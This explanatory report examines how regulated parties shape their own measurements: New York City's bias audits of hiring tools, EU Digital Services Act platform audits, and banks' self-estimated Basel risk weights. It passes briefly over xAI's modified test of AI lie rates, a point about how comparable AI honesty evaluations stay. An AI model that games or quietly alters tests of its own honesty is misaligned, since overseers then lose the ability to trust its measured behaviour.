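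The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check.

### What auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, and many described trouble getting data. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which hold much of the data needed for an audit. The law places duties on employers but does not require vendors to hand over data. Some vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and non-disclosure agreements with their customers also made sharing harder. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to obtain the data.

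The same auditor said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor would not do this, but a reader of the published summary would be unlikely to catch someone who did. Other interviewees said auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city prohibits. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the US population is female. Even if that assumption were correct, it would not show whether the tool selected men and women at different rates.

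Auditors also criticised the definitions. One said the definition of a covered tool "creates huge loopholes". Several had clients who began by asking whether an audit was worth the money. Employers' own staff did some of the early audits, on the grounds that another department counted as independent. Under the city's final rules, an independent auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer, so such audits would not comply.

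Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports they reviewed were below 0.8. But in the interviews, auditors said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining could be rational for an employer, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit that used the published ratio as evidence could cost much more.

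Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This figure is much higher than Wright and colleagues' partly because it is a share of audits, whereas theirs was a share of ratios (nine in 386). An audit that covers every category has 23 ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being below 0.8 would be 38%. The later sample was also larger. It shows that many employers publish unflattering figures, but not how many others withhold them.

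### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

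These were only potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figures do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But differences of opinion can hardly explain such a large gap on the same documents. The Comptroller attributed the gap to poor procedure, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

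A better review of published audits would still not find employers that had wrongly exempted themselves. The department relied on complaints to find them, but the Comptroller found that 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Applicants are also in a poor position to complain, because they may not know that a tool assessed them and are even less likely to know how much weight the employer gave it.

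The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these bias audits, advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. The interviews and demonstrations seem the most useful promises, because an official who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge whether the employer has described the tool's role accurately.

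It is unclear how much enforcement has changed since then. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as one of three important developments for employers that use AI. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence, but employers still decide the scope.

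Federal changes could also affect the audits. The city takes its race and sex categories from a workforce report that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending that report. The city could presumably write the categories into its own rules instead.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gave a target of November 2026 for final action, taking effect in January 2027. The city's formula does not depend on the rule, but readers would lose the usual benchmark for interpreting the ratio. Employers might then be more willing to publish low ratios, although private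 plaintiffs could still try to use those ratios in court.

### A fixed formula with a flexible scope

The city's formula made hiring tools easier to compare. Employers could not invent their own measure of bias, so Gerchick and colleagues were able to combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset and spot many of the inconsistencies. By contrast, xAI's lie rates became much harder to compare once the company modified the test.

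The law also led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is uncertain whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

But an outside metric can only measure the tools that employers have audited. An employer that expects a low ratio can give the tool's score a little less weight, conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing. The published audits therefore cannot show how biased hiring software in New York is, or whether it has improved since 2023.

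Wright and colleagues would define the scope by what a tool does. Any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claimed to use it. Employers would therefore have to pay for audits of some tools that barely affect decisions. A missing audit would also become much more informative, because an employer known to use such software could no longer explain the absence by saying it gave the score little weight.

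## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lists the obligations that auditors of the largest online platforms and search engines must assess, but the platforms supply many of the definitions that auditors apply. This is roughly the reverse of New York City's approach to bias audits, in which the city fixed the formula but left employers to decide which tools were in scope.

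The audit rules cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that Article 37 of the DSA requires each service to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform also chooses the auditor. The audited obligations range from narrow ones, such as naming a contact point for public authorities, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

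For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one obligation gets the same one as a platform that fails them all. The conclusions on individual obligations are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

### Benchmarks and materiality

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets out how auditors should work. Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then defines the audit criteria, using those benchmarks as a starting point. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods.

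The regulation partly addresses lenient benchmarks. If a platform complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the auditor should give a conclusion of "positive with comments", which is still a pass. The regulation does not specify what to do if a benchmark is too weak to satisfy the law.

Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) that the auditor must interpret the law, because otherwise the audit only tests whether the platform complies with its own reading of it. His argument is strong because Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA, and the Commission's regulation only supplements that Act. But the regulation's wording gives auditors a reasonable excuse for relying on the platform's reading.

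Auditors must also state a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or deviations would affect their conclusions. The regulation lets them express it in numbers or words and does not set a level. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 complaints and decides 8,900 within 72 hours, another 900 within seven days and 200 later. It is late in 11% of cases if "timely" means 72 hours and in 2% if it means seven days. An auditor who tolerates 5% late decisions would fail the platform under the first definition and pass it under the second. An auditor who tolerates only 1% would fail it under both.

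*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit by the accounting firm BDO, repeatedly states that "no materiality has been applied" because of the nature of the obligation. Taken literally, this means one late reply could be a failure. But BDO also gives its conclusions "in all material respects", so readers cannot tell how many late replies would have changed a result.

### What "timely" and "diligent" meant

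The published reports indicate fairly clearly that the audited companies supplied the benchmarks. BDO lists "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks" among X's responsibilities. Holznagel found similar terms in the audit of Facebook by EY, another accounting firm. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

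X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI, worked differently. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI relied more on its own judgement, although it did not always state its criteria. The three auditors handled some of the DSA's vaguer terms as follows:

| Audit | Obligation | Definition and source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, by BDO (2025) | Enforce content rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" | In accordance with X's policies (X) | Positive |
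| X, by FTI (2024) | The same | No stated definition; FTI looked at whether X treated users alike | Found inconsistent enforcement |
| X, by BDO (2025) | Confirm receipt of a report of illegal content without "undue delay" | Within seven days (X) | Positive |
| Facebook, by EY (2024) | Handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner | Within 72 hours (Meta) | EY did not dispute the definition |
| Facebook, by EY (2024) | Suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content | From seven violations in a year (Meta) | EY did not dispute the definition |

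The seven-day limit probably did not affect X's result. BDO found that X sent confirmations automatically, so X would presumably have passed even with a one-hour limit. The definition of "diligent" matters much more. FTI had found that X appeared to treat accounts with large followings or "verified" status differently from others. If X's policies allowed this, X could favour those accounts and still meet the definition in BDO's report. X may also have become more consistent between the two audits, but BDO's published steps for this obligation, an inquiry and a reading of X's rules, could hardly show whether it had.

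Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient. He considers the threshold of seven violations surprisingly generous, particularly as the resulting suspension lasts only 24 hours. Publishing such definitions is still useful because outsiders can now debate a number that Meta had not previously disclosed.

### Why auditors relied on company definitions

Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the final rules base the audit criteria on the benchmarks management uses. Auditors can therefore cite the regulation to justify using those benchmarks, but the same publication says that many audit firms and platforms had recommended this approach.

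The approach is also familiar from other assurance work. BDO conducted its audit under the standard ISAE 3000, and in such work management commonly makes a claim and the practitioner checks it. An accounting firm may reasonably hesitate to decide what "diligent" means in a new law before any court has done so. BDO acknowledges that different acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different measurements.

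But an auditor that declines to interpret the law can assess the more open-ended obligations only in a limited way. FTI showed an alternative by using readability tests to decide whether X's terms were clear and disclosing the standard it used. FTI, rather than X, chose the test, though X could dispute that choice.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that the first audits of systemic risk were cautious. Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked its risks to countermeasures. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. The audits largely reviewed procedural compliance, although the regulation also requires auditors to assess whether the countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

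### Obligations that auditors skipped

In many cases the auditor reached no conclusion. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was investigating them. EY reasoned that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

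This argument has some merit, because an auditor must have a high level of confidence in its conclusions. The regulation also allows for cases where an auditor cannot reach that level, provided it explains why. But under the same regulation, auditors who have reasonable doubts must adapt their methods to obtain the evidence they need, and an official investigation seems a good reason for doubt. EY also reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors were worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

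The omissions affected how Meta's results looked. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports that Meta fully complied with over 90% of them and needed to make adjustments in five areas. If each area was one sub-article, Meta fully complied with 49 of 54, or 91%. Including the 14 obligations that EY skipped would lower the share to 49 of 68, or 72%. Meta may have complied with those 14 as well, but nobody had found that it did.

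Meta (2024) says that a team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours supporting the audit. But the audit did not cover several of the obligations that most concerned the regulator.

FTI was more willing to reach conclusions. It assessed X's handling of systemic risk during an open investigation and was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the systemic-risk obligations. X had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but limiting their reach. One of FTI's objections was that X treated this policy only as a safeguard and didn't assess whether it might also create risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law.

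X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation. Albert thinks X could have expected this. The change does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor, and some audit regimes require companies to rotate auditors. But among the 19 platforms and search engines that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

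### The Commission's findings

The Commission also judges compliance with some of the same obligations through its own investigations. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA* reports preliminary findings from October 2025 that both companies gave researchers inadequate access to public data. The Commission also provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content.

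| Platform and obligation | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X, deceptive design | FTI: insufficient controls; BDO: none | Breach |
| X, advertising archive | FTI: compliant, with improvements suggested; BDO: none | Breach |
| X, data for researchers | BDO: none | Breach |
| Facebook, reporting illegal content | EY: none in the first round | Preliminary finding of breach |
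| Facebook and TikTok, data for researchers | EY and KPMG: none in the first round | Preliminary finding of breach |

The auditors for Facebook and TikTok gave no conclusions on these obligations. They therefore neither agreed nor disagreed with the Commission, and their benchmarks cannot explain a difference.

On deceptive design, FTI criticized X for having no established, repeatable process for finding manipulative features. The Commission instead criticized a particular feature, the "verified" checkmark, whose historical meaning it said X had misappropriated. A platform could fix the problem FTI described by writing a better procedure and still keep the checkmark.

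The clearest conflict concerns X's advertising archive. The DSA requires a searchable and reliable tool that allows queries on several criteria, and an interface through which other software can retrieve the data. X told the Commission that its auditor had reached a positive conclusion on this obligation. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) states that an audit informs the Commission's supervision, but that the Commission need not accept the outcome "at face-value".

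Much of the evidence against X was in FTI's report. FTI wrote that the archive's search output was "overly challenging for the average user", and it could not get the software interface to work. It recommended letting users search several countries at once, but did not consider the tool's faults a breach. The Commission agreed with FTI about how the tool worked, but decided that a tool limited to one advertiser in one country at a particular time did not meet the legal requirement.

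The Commission also had evidence from its own tests and from a study of advertising archives by the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst. In its tests, it retrieved reports in 15 seconds by bypassing a deliberate 200-second delay, which undermined X's argument that its technical design prevented faster responses. But new evidence cannot explain the whole conflict, because the Commission thought the failed interface alone indicated a breach. It had also sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished its audit.

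X's benchmark may not explain the conflict either. FTI does not mention one for the archive in its summary, and it was generally willing to criticise X. FTI and the Commission seem to have differed mainly in how strictly they interpreted the law, and an auditor that writes its own criteria can still make them lenient.

### Hate speech and the choice of denominator

Even when legal wording is not in dispute, a platform can look much better or worse depending on the denominator. For the last quarter of 2020, Facebook reported that its software had found about 97% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed an internal estimate that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of all hate speech on Facebook.

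Both figures could be right. Suppose users publish 2,500 hateful posts and Facebook removes 100 of them, 97 of which its software found first. The software found 97% of the removed posts, but Facebook removed only 4% of the hateful ones. If Facebook had ignored the other three, which users reported, the first figure would have risen to 100% and the second would have fallen to 3.9%.

The 97% figure helps measure how much Facebook depends on users to find the posts it removes, but not how much hate speech stays up. Facebook answered the disclosures by pointing to prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech, which it put at about five in 10,000 in mid-2021. Prevalence is a better guide to what users see, because a post with a million views counts for more than one with ten. But it can fall simply because people view more harmless content, and it depends on Facebook's definition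 of hate speech.

The DSA audits have a similar problem. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. BDO looked for such suspensions by X, found none in an audit period of about ten months, and decided that there was nothing to test. Its conclusion was "positive with comments", because X had a process in place. A more informative test would start with the users who frequently posted clearly illegal content and count how many X had suspended. This would show whether X had no such users or had failed to suspend them.

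The DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. In 2024, FTI criticised X for giving too little detail about this. A year later, BDO gave X a positive conclusion on the same reporting obligation, but did not mention accuracy indicators in its list of checks. Readers may learn little about missed content from even a correct accuracy figure if it covers only the posts that the software flagged.

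### The second round of audits

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA itself, so it has an interest in how the system looks, but it publishes detailed counts. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, these were the shares:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
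| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement. Some of it is probably real, since platforms had another year to write procedures and fix faults. But the second round included four platforms that had not been audited before, and the percentages exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. When BDO declined to assess X's systemic risk obligations, X's negative conclusions on them dropped out of the count, which would have lowered the share of negative conclusions even if X had changed nothing.

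In the second round, BDO reached no negative conclusions on X's individual obligations. It still gave X a negative overall opinion because it could not assess ten obligations, citing ongoing investigations. BDO said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". EY cited the same difficulty for Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. The overall opinions are therefore a poor way to compare these platforms.

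Auditors became more critical in some areas. The share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the requirement to tell people promptly what a platform had decided about their reports and how they could challenge the decision. It rose from zero to 23% on the requirement to give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers". Auditors who use company benchmarks can evidently still find failures, particularly when a platform misses its own deadline or has no working process.

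The Commission issued guidelines on the protection of minors in July 2025, and KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that obligation from the 2025/26 audits onwards. If so, platforms would have less room to define a "high level" of safety for themselves, though auditors would still have to decide how much evidence of it to demand.

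## Banks that estimate their own risk weights

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms define many of the terms that auditors apply to them. Banking regulators leave less to the company. They set the pass mark and write the risk-weight formula, but since Basel II, an international agreement published in 2004, they have let approved banks estimate some of its inputs. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare a bank's estimates with what happened.

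Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue encourage banks to hold too little of it, so regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness, so a €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50. Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, set the basic minimum ratio at 8% in 1988.

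### One bank, three ratios

Suppose a bank has €100 billion in loans and €4 billion in capital. Its own models give the loans an average weight of 35%, while the regulator's standard weights average 80%. An output floor would keep the bank's risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of the amount calculated with the standard weights, whatever its own models estimate.

| Basis | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Capital needed for 8% | Result |
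|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own weight, 35% | €35 billion | 11.4% | €2.8 billion | Pass |
| Standard weight, 80% | €80 billion | 5.0% | €6.4 billion | Fail |
| Floor, 72.5% of the standard figure | €58 billion | 6.9% | €4.64 billion | Fail |

The regulator set the 8% minimum, but the bank estimated its own risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ratio. By its own estimate, it could lend another €43 billion at the same average weight before reaching the minimum. Under the standard weights, it would have to raise €2.4 billion in capital or shed €37.5 billion of loans. The 35% weight could be accurate if the loans are unusually safe, but the ratio alone does not show whether they are.

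### From default estimates to risk weights

Basel I sorted assets into a few broad categories, with weights such as 0% for cash, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for consumer loans. Basel II let banks choose between two approaches. Under the standardised approach, the regulator still sets the weights, including 100% for the unsecured part of a loan to a company with no external credit rating. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank that has its supervisor's permission estimates each borrower's probability of default within the next year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

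Korsgaard (2019), in *Risk and Risk Weights*, sets out the core of the regulator's formula. Leaving aside some adjustments, the weight is proportional to

N[(N⁻¹(PD) + ρ × N⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − ρ²)] − PD

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ reflects how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the wider economy. The first term is the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. The formula subtracts the defaults expected in an average year, which banks should already have covered by other means.

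If ρ² is 0.2 and the probability of default (PD) is 1%, about 14.6% of loans default in a one-in-1,000 bad year, or 13.6% after subtracting the PD. With a PD of 0.5%, the figure after subtraction is 8.6%, so halving the estimate cuts the capital requirement by more than a third. The regulator chose the one-in-1,000 standard and everything else in the formula except the PD.

### Germany's staggered introduction

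*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested banks' estimates against later defaults in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted internal models, but they were the largest banks and made about half of the loans. The study used the central bank's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million and, from 2008, recorded the probability of default (PD) each bank reported for each borrower.

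Banks moved to internal models one portfolio at a time. Before moving a portfolio, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk adequately. Supervisors could not examine every model at once, so the process typically took about five years. A bank could not move individual loans in or out of an approved portfolio.

For several years, therefore, the same bank had some loans whose PDs determined its capital requirement and others whose PDs it reported without any effect on capital. The second group served as a control. These are the averages for 2008 to 2012 at the 45 banks:

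| Measure | Loans still under standard weights | Loans under internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Loans under internal models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. Banks underpredicted defaults on these loans in all five years, by an average of 0.8 percentage points, with a gap of 1.5 points in 2008 and 0.3 points in 2010. Germany's recession during part of the period does not seem to fully explain the gap. A recession can make any model based on past data look too optimistic, but the same banks' estimates for the control loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards.

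### Separating low estimates from safer lending

A bank that lends to safer companies should report lower PDs. To rule this out, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank's loan was already under an internal model and the other bank's model for its loan was still awaiting approval. A default on one loan normally triggers a default on the rest, so the PD describes the company rather than the loan, and both banks were estimating the same quantity.

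Suppose one bank estimates a manufacturer's probability of default (PD) at 0.3% and the other estimates it at 0.4%. Safer lending cannot explain the difference, because both estimates are for the same borrower. The first bank might be more optimistic about all borrowers, so the researchers also controlled for the general level of each bank's estimates in each year.

Banks' estimates of the same company's probability of default (PD) in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates affected required capital. At the median PD, correcting the estimate would raise required capital on an unsecured loan from about 5.2% of the loan to between 5.9% and 6.1%. Yet banks charged these companies higher interest on the loans under internal models, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their reported PDs implied. But the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment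 patterns and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

Supervisors tried to approve the best-performing models first, and the approved models were somewhat better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. The order of approval should therefore have made underprediction less likely, although banks might have moved their most optimistic models first. To be more certain, the researchers also compared loans that were all under internal models.

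### Where a low estimate gained the most

If banks were underreporting risk to save capital, they should have done so most where it saved the most. The formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small cut in a low PD saves much more capital than the same cut in a high one. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under internal models into four equal groups by reported PD:

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, using reported PDs | The same, using actual default rates |
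|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Nearly 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| About 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| About 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above about 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest, because the group with the lowest estimates will always contain some that are too low by chance. But chance should also make the highest estimates too high, and these were too low as well. The researchers also found that two banks' estimates for the same company differed more when the company had a low PD.

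Banks with lower capital ratios reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) for the same company in the same year. Among the best-capitalised banks, with ratios above 16.7%, the underprediction disappeared and even reversed. Banks that earned most of their income from lending reported lower PDs than banks with large investment banking businesses, which had less to gain from underreporting. Larger banks underreported less than smaller ones, but the researchers had no firm expectation about size because large banks have other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

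Using actual default rates instead of reported PDs would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of the increase came from the loans with the lowest reported PDs. The €34.7 billion figure is a rough calculation, and default rates from a period that includes a financial crisis may overstate long-run risk. In the peer-reviewed version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, Behn and colleagues again concluded that banks underreported risk, particularly when they had more to gain.

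### Explanations that do not require intent

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the default probabilities that banks assigned to existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to an internal model. A sudden drop would have been easy for supervisors to spot. But on loans made in the year after the reform, banks underpredicted defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. Loans under standard weights showed no such difference.

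Honest banks could produce this pattern through a winner's curse. Suppose five banks estimate a company's PD with unbiased but imperfect models, and the one with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the business. The credit register will then contain the lowest of the five estimates, though no bank misreported anything. This may explain some of the underprediction. But a bank that won business because it thought a company was safe would presumably charge less interest, and these banks charged more.

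Under the advanced version, where banks estimate more of the inputs, risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher than under the simpler version. This is some evidence against another possible cause, that supervisors locked banks into approved models they could no longer correct. If such rigid rules were the cause, banks with more discretion should have done better. However, the researchers did not have enough data for a firm statistical test.

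Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A loan officer who leaves out an unfavourable but subjective impression of a company's managers can lower the company's estimated probability of default (PD) without breaking an explicit rule. Supervisors would struggle to detect this by checking each model separately. If a portfolio of 1,000 independent loans has a true PD of 0.5%, the bank should expect five defaults a year, but by chance it will have nine or more about one year in 15. Nine defaults, though nearly twice the predicted number, are therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates the banks charged.

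### Evidence from other countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank received approval to use internal models, its ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

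The average fall is weak evidence of manipulation on its own, because Basel II's designers made requirements slightly lower under internal models to compensate banks for the cost of adopting them. Behn and colleagues' figures imply a built-in discount of 2.6 points on German company loans, about the same size as the average fall.

The fall was particularly large at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had many such banks to oversee. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no sign that weakly capitalised banks had worse models, which makes accidental error a less likely explanation. They also found that, among banks that failed between 2007 and 2010, reported riskiness rose before failure at those without internal models but not at those with them. At weakly capitalised banks with internal models, it fell.

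Korsgaard cites a 2017 study by Berg and Koziol that found inconsistencies in how different banks rated the same loans. In 2010 the British regulator asked several banks to assess a common portfolio, and the capital requirements they calculated varied widely. Two banks with identical loans and capital could therefore report different ratios. These differences do not prove that any bank was gaming the rules, since careful banks can reach different estimates from limited data.

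### The case for internal models

Standard weights also cause problems because they treat very different loans alike. Suppose a bank expects to earn €0.80 a year on a €100 loan to a safe company and €1.60 on one to a risky company. If both loans have a weight of 100%, each requires €8 of capital, so the bank earns 20% on its capital from the risky loan and 10% from the safe one, which rewards it for choosing the riskier borrower. With accurate weights of 40% for the safe company and 160% for the risky one, the returns would be 25% and 12.5%, and the bank would have a reason to prefer the safe company.

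This was a common criticism of Basel I and one of the main reasons for Basel II. Internal models appeared to steer lending as intended. Behn and colleagues found that German banks that adopted the models increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with a low estimated probability of default. But the banks understated the risk of these companies the most. Large banks also gained more of this growth, because small ones could not afford the models.

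Korsgaard gives a more favourable account of risk weights. Across 48 large European banks, average risk weights explained about half of the variation in credit losses projected in a 2018 stress test, which estimated how banks would cope with a severe recession. Banks make those projections themselves, often with models similar to the ones they use for risk weights, so the same error could affect both figures. He therefore also compared the weights with how much the value of banks' assets fluctuated, estimated from share prices, and again found a clear relationship. However, the weights predicted later credit losses less well than this market measure did, particularly at banks with internal models.

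These results are compatible with the German ones. If every bank halved its risk weights, the weights would be just as strongly correlated with losses, but every bank would need only half as much capital. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate all their PDs. Korsgaard's findings support using internal models to distinguish safer loans from riskier ones, but not to set the overall amount of capital.

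### How supervisors responded

One response was to check the models more thoroughly. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a targeted review of internal models. Behn and colleagues report that it involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Many banks have more than 100 models each, with thousands of parameters, so even a review on this scale had to be selective.

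The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international standards, also restricted what banks could model. Under its 2017 reforms, banks must use standard weights for shares. For loans to large companies and other banks, they may estimate the PD but not the loss after a default. These loans rarely default. If 1,000 companies each have a PD of 0.05%, a bank should expect one default every two years, so it would need decades of records to tell 0.05% from 0.1%.

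The reforms also set a minimum PD of 0.05% for company loans, whatever the model estimates. This would have made little difference to the safest-looking German loans, because their average reported PD was already 0.06%. Their actual default rate was 0.53%.

The output floor is the broadest limit, because it applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets whatever the source of the error. In the example with €100 billion of loans, it would raise the bank's risk-weighted assets from €35 billion to €58 billion, and the bank would need another €0.64 billion of capital. The bank would pass with a floor of up to 62.5%, because its €4 billion of capital can support up to €50 billion of risk-weighted assets.

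A floor limits underreporting but does not prevent it. If the standard figure of €80 billion were accurate, the bank could still report €58 billion and raise its ratio from 5.0% to 6.9%. The German averages suggest this matters in practice. Loans under internal models had an average weight of 49.0%, about 80% of the 61.6% average for loans under standard weights, so a floor of 72.5% might not have affected the average bank. The comparison is rough because the loans were different.

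Once the floor applies, the standard weights determine how much capital a bank needs for an extra loan. The bank may then have reason to choose riskier borrowers within a category, as under Basel I. This effect could be strong where few companies have external credit ratings. Only about 0.1% of the companies in the German sample had a rating. Under Basel II's standard weights, an unsecured loan to any of the others had a weight of 100%, however safe the company was.

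In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Behn and colleagues argued that the added complexity of Basel III, the Committee's later set of rules, was unlikely to make the system more stable, and they favoured simpler, more transparent rules. Basel III does include a simple check, a minimum ratio of capital to unweighted assets. The bank in the example would have a ratio of 4% whatever its models estimated, though the ratio would also stay at 4% if the bank replaced all its safe loans with risky ones.

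### The floor and the American rules in late 2026

In March 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk in the largest banks' capital requirements (*Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the March proposals formally rescind a 2023 plan that never took effect.

The 2023 plan included an output floor of 72.5%. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), large banks would have had to calculate their risk-weighted assets in two ways, and the floor effectively added a third calculation. The new proposal drops the double calculation. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, describes the proposal as a rejection of the output floor. This may make little practical difference for credit risk, because a floor under banks' estimates has no purpose if banks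 no longer make them. A floor would still matter for models of trading losses.

If regulators set all the weights, the dispute shifts to how high they should be. The 2023 plan would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave no new estimate when she testified to Congress on 1 December 2026. She expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*.

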